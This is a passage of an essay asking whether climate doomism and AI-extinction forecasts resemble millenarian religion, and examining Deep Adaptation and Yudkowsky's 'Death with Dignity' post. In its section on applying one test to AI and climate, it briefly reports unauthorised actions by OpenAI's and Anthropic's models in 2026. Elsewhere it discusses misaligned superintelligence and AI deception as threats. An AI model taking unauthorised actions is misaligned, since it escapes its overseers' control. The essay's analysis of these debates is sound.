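The forecast for 2027 will be the most informative. The authors defined the milestone and said it was likely, so they would lose some credibility if they missed. That would count as roughly one miss rather than several, though, because they all relied on much the same evidence. Hubinger's figure is almost impossible to discredit this way, because he thinks humanity will probably survive until 2036. Coxon's "might" is compatible with almost any probability. Hallam did not define mass starvation, so he could point to a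 regional famine in 2029 and claim he was right.

For warming to reach 3°C by 2050, as the campaign claims, it would have to rise from today's 1.4°C by almost 0.7°C per decade, more than twice the recent rate. If warming has not sped up dramatically by the early 2030s, the claim will already look wrong.

### What do people do when the date passes?

The classic study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the believers first. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had previously avoided publicity then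 began calling newspapers and seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. In his view, believers who had given up jobs and possessions could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that they had been right.

Thomas Kelly challenged this account in 2025, after reading newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that most of it soon fell apart afterwards. He also found that the researchers had interfered by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the events at the climax of the book. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's later life fits his argument less well, since she went on delivering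 messages from space beings under another name for decades. Even so, because the researchers helped to cause what they observed, their study is poor evidence that failed prophecy generally strengthens belief. It doesn't justify predicting that climate doomists or AI pessimists will become more fervent when their predictions fail.

Forecasters responded in different ways. McPherson sometimes said nothing. His interview with Kanth came out in October 2018, just after the date he had given for the collapse of industrial civilisation, and in it he mentioned neither that date nor the 6°C of warming he had forecast for the same year. He did say that he had often changed his mind, always in favour of an earlier extinction. Wadhams moved his date several times, by a year or two each time, while keeping the same theory. Hallam lowered his forecast from six billion deaths to four billion and cited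 a new authority.

Reinterpretation is harder to judge because it can be honest. McPherson had said that a few people would outlive their habitat, so he could have claimed that extinction had begun on schedule, but in the end he admitted the error. Yudkowsky's statement that his younger self was a different person could also have been an excuse, but he explained his mistake and changed his theory as well as his dates.

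The AI Futures Project is the only one of these forecasters that has publicly graded a whole set of its predictions, including the embarrassing ones. Its staff also tried to work out why their model had assigned such a low probability to the acceleration that METR reported in November, but said they had reached no strong conclusions. This makes them easier to trust than forecasters who never check. But grading only shows how wrong a forecast was, and the project's dates for 2027 and beyond could still fail as badly as Wadhams's did.

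## Are these movements forms of millenarian religion?

Many people announced a date for the end before McPherson did. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites a list of more than 200 such predictions, most from Jewish, Christian or Muslim sources. Critics of climate doomists and AI pessimists think their recent warnings belong on the same list, and accuse both movements of millenarianism, the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of this world, usually through catastrophe.

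The claim that these movements are millenarian is stronger as an explanation of why people believe than as an observation that some activists sound like preachers. Western culture has an old story in which prophets warn a sinful world, disaster follows, and the faithful inherit something better. Many people still take it literally. Middlebury's *New Book by Christopher Star Explores Ancient Ideas About Apocalypse* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 39 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. In 1983 the political scientist Michael Barkun described a secular version that had developed alongside the religious one, and Pielke's *The New Apocalypticism* applies Barkun's account to climate change. Perhaps people who have lost the religion keep the story and attach it to whatever technology frightens them. If so, they would feel just as certain whether or not the danger was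 real, and their certainty would not be evidence for it.

### Cohn's five criteria

Many versions of the charge go back to the historian Norman Cohn. Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, studied poor people in western Europe who followed self-appointed prophets between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. Some expected a final massacre of the wicked, whom they variously identified as the Jews, the clergy or the rich, and then a kingdom without suffering or sin. According to Cohn, millenarian movements always picture salvation as:

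- collective: the faithful enjoy it together
- terrestrial: it happens on this earth and not in heaven
- imminent: it comes soon and suddenly
- total: it makes life perfect, not merely better
- miraculous: supernatural powers bring it about or help to.

These criteria describe how people expect to be saved, so a prediction of extinction alone does not meet the definition. The table below compares each movement's hopes with the criteria. It also includes AI utopians, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expect AI to bring abundance and perhaps let people live on as software.

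| Is salvation... | Climate doomists | AI pessimists such as MIRI | AI utopians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective? | Partly: small communities may get through a collapse together | Yes, if an AI ever has the right goals | Yes in principle, though the rich may benefit first |
| Terrestrial? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though partly inside computers |
| Imminent? | No: collapse comes first | No: safe superintelligence may be generations away | Yes, often within decades |
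| Total? | No: life is simpler and often harder | Yes, if anyone builds it safely | Yes |
| Miraculous? | No | No, though the AI would far exceed human powers | No, with the same reservation |

Only the utopians come close to Cohn's definition. Climate doomists offer little salvation. Collapsologists hope for self-sufficient villages, Bendell hopes to save what he can, and McPherson expects no survivors. AI pessimists do envision a paradise. Ben Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that, in Yudkowsky's account, an AI with exactly the right goals would create a permanent utopia. But Yudkowsky does not expect one soon and, unlike a typical millenarian, wants governments to forbid attempts to build such an AI.

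The idea of paradise has been part of academic research on existential risk from the beginning. Beard and Torres divide this research into three waves. The first was openly techno-utopian and transhumanist, meaning its members hoped to overcome the limits of the human body with technology. The second grew out of longtermism, an ethical view that aims to create as much value as possible over the very long run, and the third came from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Both paradise and disaster still appear in the public debate. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, describes a choice between "a grand Silicon Valley utopia" and a disaster nobody can comprehend.

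Cohn's criteria describe salvation, but critics usually apply them to the catastrophe. Applied this way, AI doom meets the first four, and climate doomism meets most of them. A warning from astronomers that an asteroid big enough to kill everyone would hit in ten years would also meet the first four. Any real threat of extinction is collective, earthly and total, and people who discover one late will call it imminent. Only the fifth criterion, supernatural agency, would distinguish a religious prophecy from the astronomers' warning.

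Thelot argues that superintelligence meets even that criterion in spirit. He calls it "quasi-magical" and compares it with the Antichrist, who deceives people by seeming good. The comparison is somewhat convincing when people credit a superintelligence with powers they can't specify, but less so when they talk about deception or skill at research, because engineers can test existing systems for both.

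Some scholars define the term more broadly. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary, includes secular movements and describes an "avertive" type, whose members believe that people can prevent the catastrophe if they respond correctly. This description fits MIRI and Extinction Rebellion well, except for its promise of collective salvation. It would also fit the scientists who campaigned to save the ozone layer. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, notes that scholars use the word in so many ways that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. Calling a warning millenarian therefore doesn't show whether it is true.

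### Bruckner and Hulme on climate

The French philosopher Pascal Bruckner finds Christian guilt throughout environmentalism. In an extract in The Dish's *Sinning Against The Earth* (2013), he calls the carbon footprint "the gaseous equivalent of Original Sin", because everyone leaves one just by breathing. In City Journal's *Apocalyptic Daze*, he says Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* uses preachers' old technique of terrifying an audience and then offering a way out. The film's advertising gave humanity ten years to avert a catastrophe, and Gore then recommended low-energy light bulbs and correct tyre pressure. Bruckner calls these "propitiatory gestures", meant to give frightened people the illusion of action.

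Bruckner is right that checking tyres will not stop global warming, but this is an argument for larger measures, which most climate campaigners also want. He says he does not mean to minimise the danger. The Breakthrough Institute's *End of the World — or Decline of the West?*, a sympathetic review of his book, explains that he distinguishes two kinds of ecology. People who hold the rational kind treat environmental damage as a problem that human ingenuity can solve, while the others see it as proof that civilisation itself is unsustainable. Sharman (2013), in *Book Review*, found the book frustrating because it ignores the large body of climate science. This is a serious omission. Bruckner complains that the language of fear has no word for "maybe", but IPCC authors follow a written scale for expressing uncertainty.

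The Breakthrough Institute's reviewer says modern stories of environmental catastrophe have the same structure as the Christian one. Bruckner's own essay contradicts this on the point that mattered most to Cohn. He writes that Christians saw the apocalypse as a hopeful revelation of God's kingdom, but that today's version "has nothing to offer".

Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer, criticizes an ideology he calls climatism. *Warm Planet, Cool Heads*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his definition of it as the settled belief that human-caused climate change is the dominant explanation of social, economic and ecological events. In a synopsis of his book *Climate Change Isn't Everything*, Hulme says that people now explain everything from wildfires to Russia's invasion of Ukraine this way. He regards climate change as a serious danger but "not a collective existential one".

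Hulme also criticises "deadline-ism", the habit of telling people that time is about to run out. One example he gives is the climate clock in New York's Union Square, which counts down to 22 July 2029. He thinks such deadlines cause panic and narrow thinking, and eventually make people disengage. He cites Charles McBryde, a TikTok host who called himself a "climate doomer" in 2021, as someone drawn in by apocalyptic rhetoric. If Hulme is right, mainstream campaigners contribute to doomism even though they reject it.

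According to The Earthbound Report (2023), many of Hulme's examples do not fit his definition. For instance, Hulme complains that armed forces call climate change a "threat multiplier". The phrase means that climate change worsens existing threats, so the generals are not treating it as the dominant cause. This objection suggests that climatism is less widespread than Hulme thinks. It does not address his criticism of deadlines, which the history of the "12 years" slogan supports.

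Skrimshire (2019), in *Activism for End Times*, reports that one critic called Extinction Rebellion a "new millenarian cult" and that a climate campaigner compared it with the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Münster and with ISIS. Skrimshire traces the assumption that millenarians are violent largely to Norman Cohn, who linked medieval sects to Nazism and Stalinism. But Gerrard Winstanley's Diggers, who occupied land during the English Civil War in the hope of a coming millennium, were explicitly pacifist. Skrimshire also objects that critics who treat every radical movement as the same old fanaticism discredit its claims without examining them. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, Cohn attributed a "paranoiac delusion" to the followers of medieval prophets and of Hitler and Lenin, but later gave up part of this diagnosis, deciding that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena.

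### Geraci, Thelot, and Gebru and Torres on AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison between AI and Christianity in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it at length. Geraci writes that early Jews and Christians felt alienated from the world and expected God to replace it and resurrect them in glorified bodies. Some popular writers on robotics, he says, expect to upload their minds into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise. Without God to bring this about, they rely on evolution, which they believe guarantees that machines will surpass us.

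The close resemblance to millenarian religion applies to optimists about AI. The writers Geraci describes were sure of a happy ending, whereas MIRI's researchers think the default outcome is death. The young Yudkowsky fits better, since he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and assumed it would automatically be moral. He later abandoned that assumption, which removed the guarantee of a good outcome that had made the comparison so close.

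Thelot extends the comparison to the pessimists. He finds six stages in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's existence, a rescue and a utopia. In his AI version, human bodies are the corrupt world, mass unemployment is the suffering, misaligned superintelligence is the threat, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. To complete the pattern, though, he has to combine the beliefs of people who disagree, since it is mainly the utopians who promise escape from mortal bodies and mainly the pessimists who warn of the threat. He also says the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise in both the Christian and the AI story, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI cataclysm is neither inevitable nor necessary.

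In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a different ancestry. They grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that the wish to build a general AI that would create utopia descends from twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. On this view, many of the people warning against such an AI belong to the same tradition as the companies racing to build it.

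That history explains a good deal about early institutions such as MIRI. It explains less about Hinton and Bengio, who came to see the danger through decades of work on machine learning. Gebru and Torres also conclude that researchers should stop trying to build all-purpose AI and work on systems for well-defined tasks, so they agree with MIRI about part of the remedy. Torres does not think that fear of extinction is a delusion, either. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) writes that humanity's predicament has worsened since 2017 and that the decline seems to be speeding up.

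Pinker begins by quoting the passage of *AI 2027* in which the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it exterminates everyone, which makes the paradise a trap. He also points out that Scott Alexander's stated odds of extinction, between one in five and one in three, make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison shows how high the odds are, but not whether they are wrong. Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth. Whether Pinker's objection to the odds is right does not depend on any similarity between the forecast and Christianity.

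### A century of extinction panics

Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, sees fears of climate collapse and AI doom as part of a recurring pattern. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes a similar mood in the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic. In 1924 Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", which argued that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* showed robots wiping out the human race. When it opened in Tokyo, it so alarmed the biologist Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build benevolent robots as a defence.

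Harper calls these episodes elite panics because prominent people create them at times of social change, partly out of anxiety about their own position. In his view, they are panics because they assume humanity is too selfish and violent to save itself. He says today's fears are not baseless just because of their resemblance to past fears, and Churchill's essay shows why. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town at a stroke, and 21 years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. He was broadly right about the weapon, and humanity has so far survived it. Governments also acted on some of the fear, agreeing less than a year after his essay to ban chemical and biological weapons in war.

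Landau-Taylor draws a more sceptical lesson from much the same history. He found no popular fear before the First World War, even during the Industrial Revolution, that technology would destroy civilisation. Since then people have feared nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and AI in turn. In each case, he says, thinkers describe something that could in principle destroy civilisation, and campaigners then jump to claiming that it soon will. After waiting 20 or 30 years, the public loses interest.

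Landau-Taylor's warning about the step from "possible" to "soon" is fair, but some of the disasters on his list failed to arrive partly because people acted. He notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A count of apocalypses that never came therefore includes both false alarms and successful warnings. He also distinguishes all these fears from millenarianism, since millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, and he says each prediction still needs to be judged on its technical merits.

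### Should the same test apply to AI and climate?

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the comparison to distinguish between the two dangers. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, give priority to AI risk. The undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies who wrote the essay thought they should put climate change first. To this writer, Ord's much higher estimate of the risk from AI seemed to rest on a religious narrative.

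The argument that AI predictions are more like religion than climate predictions are has three parts. First, climate scientists have made predictions that came true, while AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for instance, began in 1981, cost $850 million and ended in 1992 with little to show for it. Second, a virtual heaven and a single entity that remakes the world resemble Christian doctrine much more closely than rising temperatures do. Third, climate change is a process governed by causes that people can already observe, whereas the Last Judgement and an AI takeover are sudden events that break with all previous history.

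One commenter, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, replied that environmentalism has strong apocalyptic tendencies too, and that sociologists have long compared parts of it to religious sects. The commenter also thought the essay compared the wrong predictions. Climate scientists have been right about temperature, and some forecasters have been right about AI progress, but the final catastrophe has not happened in either case. Anyone who discounts AI warnings for their religious tone should discount climate warnings for the same reason.

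The commenter has the stronger argument. The essay compares the most careful climate scientists with some of the boldest AI forecasters. If it had compared McPherson with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, climate would have looked like the religion. The essay's contrast between climate change as a process and AI doom as an event is also weak, since climate doomists talk about thresholds and some AI researchers fear that humans will lose influence gradually. But the essay is right that the physics of warming has a much better record than any theory of superintelligence.

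Another commenter asked whether the scientist who first proposed the greenhouse effect, in 1824, was closer to a prophet, because temperatures had not yet begun to rise. A theory can be good before anyone observes what it predicts. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them about a century later. But physicists had precise equations that could have failed other tests in the meantime, and nobody has equations of that quality for a future AI's goals.

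The author, who cites nothing later than 2022, was willing to change position and agreed that the risk became somewhat more credible when told that AI had recently beaten several forecasts. The author also said that general AI would deserve a higher priority than climate change if it existed but was contained, and that near-escapes would raise its priority further. The unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are the kind of evidence the author had asked for, although they were not attempts to take over the world.

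### The Stoics and the solar system

In the blog post *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (nescio13, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that apocalyptic science can't simply be Christianity in disguise if it existed before Christianity. He points to the Roman Stoic Seneca, whose work on comets assumes that the solar system is unstable and that worlds repeatedly end in catastrophe. According to Salon (2023), Xenophanes and Empedocles held similar views, and all three expected humanity to reappear after each extinction.

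Schliesser grants that fear of a catastrophe caused by humans "manifestly is" connected with Christianity, and says that many millenarian ideas, mostly from Protestant sects, resurfaced in environmentalism and longtermism. Climate doomism and AI doom both concern catastrophes that humans cause. The Stoic example therefore shows that science can produce the idea of an apocalypse without Christian influence, but not that the idea arose this way in these two movements.

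A better reason to doubt the Christian origin is that permanent extinction is a fairly new idea. Torres says that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible, including the few who thought it could die out temporarily. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian recalls finding hundreds of books on the history of judgement day and none on the history of human extinction. Extinction has no judge, no meaning and no people who are saved, so people who fear it have departed from the Christian story of judgement on its central point.

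After Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687, the stability of the solar system became one of the first big open questions, and Schliesser thinks this was almost certainly because people were familiar with Seneca. Mathematicians worked on it for much of the eighteenth century and found the planets more stable than anyone had hoped, which dispelled the fear that the solar system was unstable for a while. Schliesser doubts that any discovery could similarly dispel fears about climate change or AI today. People disagree about who should pay to prevent climate change and what kind of society they want, and AI systems that improve themselves may change too quickly for humans to follow.

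### What does a religious origin prove?

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. The question about the planets may have come from Stoic cosmology, but mathematicians answered it by calculation, and its origin didn't affect the answer. Thelot fairly clearly commits this fallacy. He infers from the likeness between AI warnings and older prophecies that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an "expression of repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because a misaligned AI would be just as dangerous if the people who predicted it had borrowed their imagery from the Book of Revelation.

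A warning's resemblance to religion might still be weak evidence against it. Suppose that 90 per cent of false warnings of extinction sound religious, and that 80 per cent of true ones do too, since they would also involve mass death and urgent calls to change. Someone who gives a danger a 20 per cent chance of being real, and notices that the warning sounds religious, should lower that to about 18 per cent. A larger drop would require showing that true warnings sound religious much less often than false ones.

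The origin of a belief matters more when it shows that people would have held the belief whatever the evidence. Even then, it only removes a reason for believing. Suppose a reader puts the danger at 5 per cent on the technical arguments alone, then raises this to 20 per cent because so many specialists are worried. If the reader later learns that the specialists' worry came from an old story, the estimate should go back to 5 per cent, not zero.

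Some evidence suggests that non-technical needs contribute to belief in AI doom. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that many people join the movement from strict evangelical, Mormon or Orthodox Jewish backgrounds, and suspected that a choice between salvation and destruction offers them "relief from uncertainty". This is one person's impression, and it would be better supported if a survey found that people with such backgrounds gave a higher p(doom) than colleagues who knew the same arguments.

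How a group behaves is better evidence of millenarianism than how its predictions sound. CenSAMM lists features that the biblical scholar Dale Allison found in millenarian movements in many cultures, including a charismatic leader, a fresh revelation, strong loyalty and the reinterpretation of disappointed hopes. These features bear directly on whether members can correct a mistake, and outsiders can check for some of them.

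One test is how a group treats dissent. The forum's readers praised an essay that called their main cause a religious narrative, and one who upvoted it said AI risk would most likely turn out to be another failed apocalypse. Christiano and Alexander disagree with Yudkowsky in public without leaving the field. On the climate side, Bendell answered his critics line by line and conceded several errors, though he also accused them of misrepresenting him. But polite critics are easy to tolerate, so it would be more revealing to know whether people who work on AI safety or Deep Adaptation keep their friends and funding if they come to think the danger is small.

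Another test is whether people revise their predictions in only one direction after an error. Someone who follows the evidence should sometimes become less alarmed. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier, while McPherson said that whenever he changed his mind, he predicted an earlier extinction. On this test, he looks much more like a prophet than the project's forecasters do.

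Agreement among outsiders is the hardest to fake, because outsiders don't share the group's culture and gain nothing from its conclusions. The scientific consensus on warming has this kind of support, but it falls far short of predicting inevitable collapse. On AI, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction far lower than the specialists did. The specialists may know something the superforecasters don't, but the size of the gap is a reason to discount the specialists' confidence until they can persuade more people who had no prior interest in the end of the world.

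## What does it mean to accept doom with dignity?

Bendell and Yudkowsky both say that people who expect catastrophe should give up false hope, stay level-headed and keep acting well. Bendell is advising people on how to live through a collapse, while Yudkowsky is addressing people who are still trying to prevent extinction, even though they think they will probably fail.

### Deep Adaptation's four questions

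Bendell offers questions for groups to discuss instead of a plan, because he thinks a plan would imply that people can manage what is coming. The Deep Adaptation Forum, the network that grew up around his paper, uses four:

- **Resilience:** what do we most value that we want to keep, and how? City planners usually mean better drains or flood walls. Bendell prefers the psychologists' meaning, in which a person who recovers from a loss may come out of it with different priorities.
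- **Relinquishment:** what should we give up because holding on to it would do more harm? His examples include moving away from coasts, closing vulnerable industrial plants and expecting to consume less.
- **Restoration:** what could we bring back to help us? He suggests seasonal diets, rewilded land and games that need no electricity.
- **Reconciliation:** with what and whom shall we make peace?

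The fourth question, about making peace, came later than the others. In *People need hope, Jem*, Bendell (2019) wrote that some readers shaken by his paper were now calling for anything that might stop collapse, however draconian. He still thought bold emission cuts were essential, but he wanted Deep Adaptation to prepare people for "what is now inevitable". Making peace includes accepting one's own death. It also includes settling quarrels between classes, generations and countries, because he feared that frightened people would tear one another apart.

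In the same essay he compares industrial society to a patient with a terminal diagnosis. He argues that telling a dying person not to give up hope can be cruel, because they may spend their last days in denial instead of finding out what still matters. He recommends "radical hope", an idea he takes from Native American elders who realised their way of life was ending and chose a new hope that was still possible. People should keep reducing harm, he says, because it is the right way to live, "not because it will work".

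Bendell (2026), in *The Deep Adaptation Framework*, added two more questions that he said completed the set. They are what people can take back from dominant systems (reclamation) and what they can nurture (regeneration). He now describes collapse as a slow, irreversible decline that began around 2015, and warns that people who picture a sudden event may put off acting. This gives his followers something to do today. But he also says most people will experience collapse as a rising cost of living, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary economic trouble.

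### Grief circles and mutual aid

The Deep Adaptation Forum holds a "Community Grief Circle" on Zoom about once a month, with poetry, music, ritual and listening. The organisers describe grief as a normal part of adjusting to loss and "not a bottomless pit". Participants can grieve for political and personal losses as well as for the climate, though the organisers say the event is not designed for recently bereaved people.

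The circle is one of about a dozen kinds of online group that the Deep Adaptation Forum runs each month, according to the Forum's *Let's get connected*. Its events are open to adults who recognise that collapse is likely. Almost a year after its launch, the Forum counted up to 15,000 participants in its social networks and had six paid freelancers and more than fifty volunteers.

Most of this is emotional support, which is limited mutual aid for people who expect dry taps and malnutrition. In *Why Deep Adaptation needs re-localisation*, Slater and Bendell describe a further stage, in which people who have spent some time coming to terms with the end of their way of life start rebuilding local economies. Bendell left his professorship after publishing a book in 2023 and has been developing a farm school in Indonesia. But in 2026 he conceded that some people in Deep Adaptation communities hesitate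 to move beyond emotional coping. If collapse comes in the form he expects, neighbours who can grow food will be more useful than emotional support from people on another continent.

### What was the joke in Yudkowsky's post?

In a post of 1 April 2022 titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people working on it should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

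A MIRI colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the post's title and final answer were jokes. The title was a joke because an attitude to death is not really a strategy. In the final answer, Yudkowsky pretends to reassure a reader who hopes the post is an April Fools' prank. The rest was sincere, although his "0%" chance of survival meant a very low chance, not literally zero. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to share his outlook. Five of them had answered a survey a year earlier, estimating the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

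Much of the post warns against comforting assumptions. A researcher whose plan works only if alignment is easy might reason that everyone dies if it isn't, so it makes sense to assume that it is. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8 per cent chance of being the real one. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly went well and people were ready to use it, which would require them to be watching the real world.

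He also rejects desperate and unethical acts. People who invent wild schemes tend to dismiss every objection by saying that we are all doomed otherwise, and their schemes usually do harm. If people lied to the public to keep it calm, or to supporters to raise money, nobody could trust them if a real chance of survival came. He also advises against running through the streets wailing, because it would make the belief look foolish.

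This restraint rests partly on Yudkowsky's prediction that, in practice, no extreme and unethical act would save the world. He says he would not commit one unless it really would. One commenter replied that people should break ethical rules if doing so improved humanity's odds even slightly. Another answered that people who think they have found such a case are usually wrong and often make things worse, which is a good practical reason for a firm rule. A reader who trusts their own judgement more than Yudkowsky recommends could still decide that their case is the exception, and a belief in near-certain doom makes that more tempting.

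### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky defines dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the log odds in bits are:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.61 |
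| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.25 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | about 2 to 1 | 1.02 |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit of log odds, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. A pessimist can therefore see a project as solid progress even if it leaves humanity almost certainly doomed.

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the measure, because it helps people with very different estimates talk to each other. Suppose he puts the risk of doom at 20 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it at 99, and then researchers make a major breakthrough. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10 per cent and Yudkowsky his to 98. In percentage points they seem to disagree about how much the breakthrough helped, but in log odds both have moved by roughly one bit. Another commenter compared them to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that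 land lies to the west but not how far away it is. They can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep going west.

Survival, though, depends on the probability. One bit, which doubles the odds, adds 17 percentage points when it raises humanity's chances from 50 to 67 per cent, but only one when it raises them from 1 to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's own effort, by his account, followed the probability. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the odds seemed closer to even and effort counted for most. By 2022 he was taking some time off.

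The two goals can also recommend different choices. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival and someone proposes a gamble that is equally likely to change it to 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. The average probability is then:

(0.1% + 5%) / 2 = 2.55%

The gamble more than doubles the chance of survival. But the average log odds are:

(−9.96 − 4.25) / 2 = −7.11 bits

This is about half a bit worse than the −6.63 bits humanity started with, so someone who maximised expected log odds would refuse.

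The conflict comes from scoring each result separately and then averaging the scores. Averaging the probabilities first gives the gamble a 2.55 per cent chance, or −5.26 bits, and both goals then favour it. A commenter noticed that averaging the scores could even make learning the truth seem bad. Suppose a free test would show whether a 1 per cent chance was really 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, with each result equally likely. The test would not change anyone's chance of survival, but it would lower the expected log odds by 1.2 bits, which would be odd if the aim is for people to face reality.

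A reply in the same discussion defended log odds as a rule of thumb for people who expect many more chances to improve their position. A gambler with years of betting ahead should not risk everything on one slightly favourable bet. If humanity were going to gain another ten bits later whatever happened now, its chance of survival would rise from 1 to 91 per cent without the gamble. With the gamble, it would end at either 51 or 98 per cent, an average of about 74, so refusing would be right. But anyone who confidently expected those ten bits should have put the chance of survival at 91 per cent from the start. For people who really are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, log odds are better for staying motivated than for choosing between gambles.

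### Refusing to die with dignity

The most prominent comment on the post, by the user AI_WAIFU, rejected the framing with an obscenity. The commenter did not dispute the odds but said that trying to die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up" and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a future they wanted. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI thought that people who refuse to think about death may lose touch with reality and that people who dwell on it may lose the will to work, so he advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever helped.

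In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish proposed a different phrase for what he considered the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind can limit the damage and lose slowly, or can work out which unlikely cards (the "outs") would still win the game and play to be ready for them. "Dying with dignity" made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who is at peace but no longer fighting to survive. He wanted to keep hope as a motive while admitting the odds were bad. He conceded that his phrase might encourage the wishful thinking Yudkowsky had warned about, and said that people without a real out should look for one instead of pretending that whatever plan is at hand would work.

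The main defence of Yudkowsky's post is that it only restates the aim of surviving. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a reader's short summary, starts from the problem that people who can't see a likely way to succeed often do nothing. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that success is likely, which would distort their other beliefs. Yudkowsky's solution is to change the goal from surviving to improving the odds. This defence is mostly right, since he says outright that accepting death without a fight would earn no dignity. But many readers took the phrase as resignation, and a phrase meant to motivate people has to be judged partly by how they understand it.

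Readers reported opposite effects. One wrote that the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had convinced two out of three friends, including the student, not to. Some people wanted to hear it with others, and Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* adapts the post as a speech for a non-religious winter gathering.

### MIRI turns to the public

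In the post, Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody would listen in the end. He thought that even if the most careful companies stopped, another would destroy the world about a year later. MIRI's technical work was also going badly. Soares had written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed.

The public then proved more receptive than MIRI expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs in a TIME article that was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter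 than humans. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them at least to prepare an off-switch so that they could halt it later.

Bourgon called such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better placed to contribute through research, including research that could support regulation. A reader objected that the plan would fail politically and discourage people from technical work.

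In its first newsletter since 2022, MIRI reported that it was spending far more time on writing and media appearances, and that its team was growing again. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in 2025, along with the proposed treaty. In *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, the organisation told donors that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, and cited the book as some evidence that it could succeed outside its usual work. MIRI has won attention, but governments have not agreed to the ban it wants.

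MIRI's change fits the advice in Yudkowsky's 2022 post better than it fits the post's forecast. He had told people to watch for a surprise that made survival more likely and to be ready to use it. MIRI found one in public opinion, where he had not expected it, and reorganised around it.

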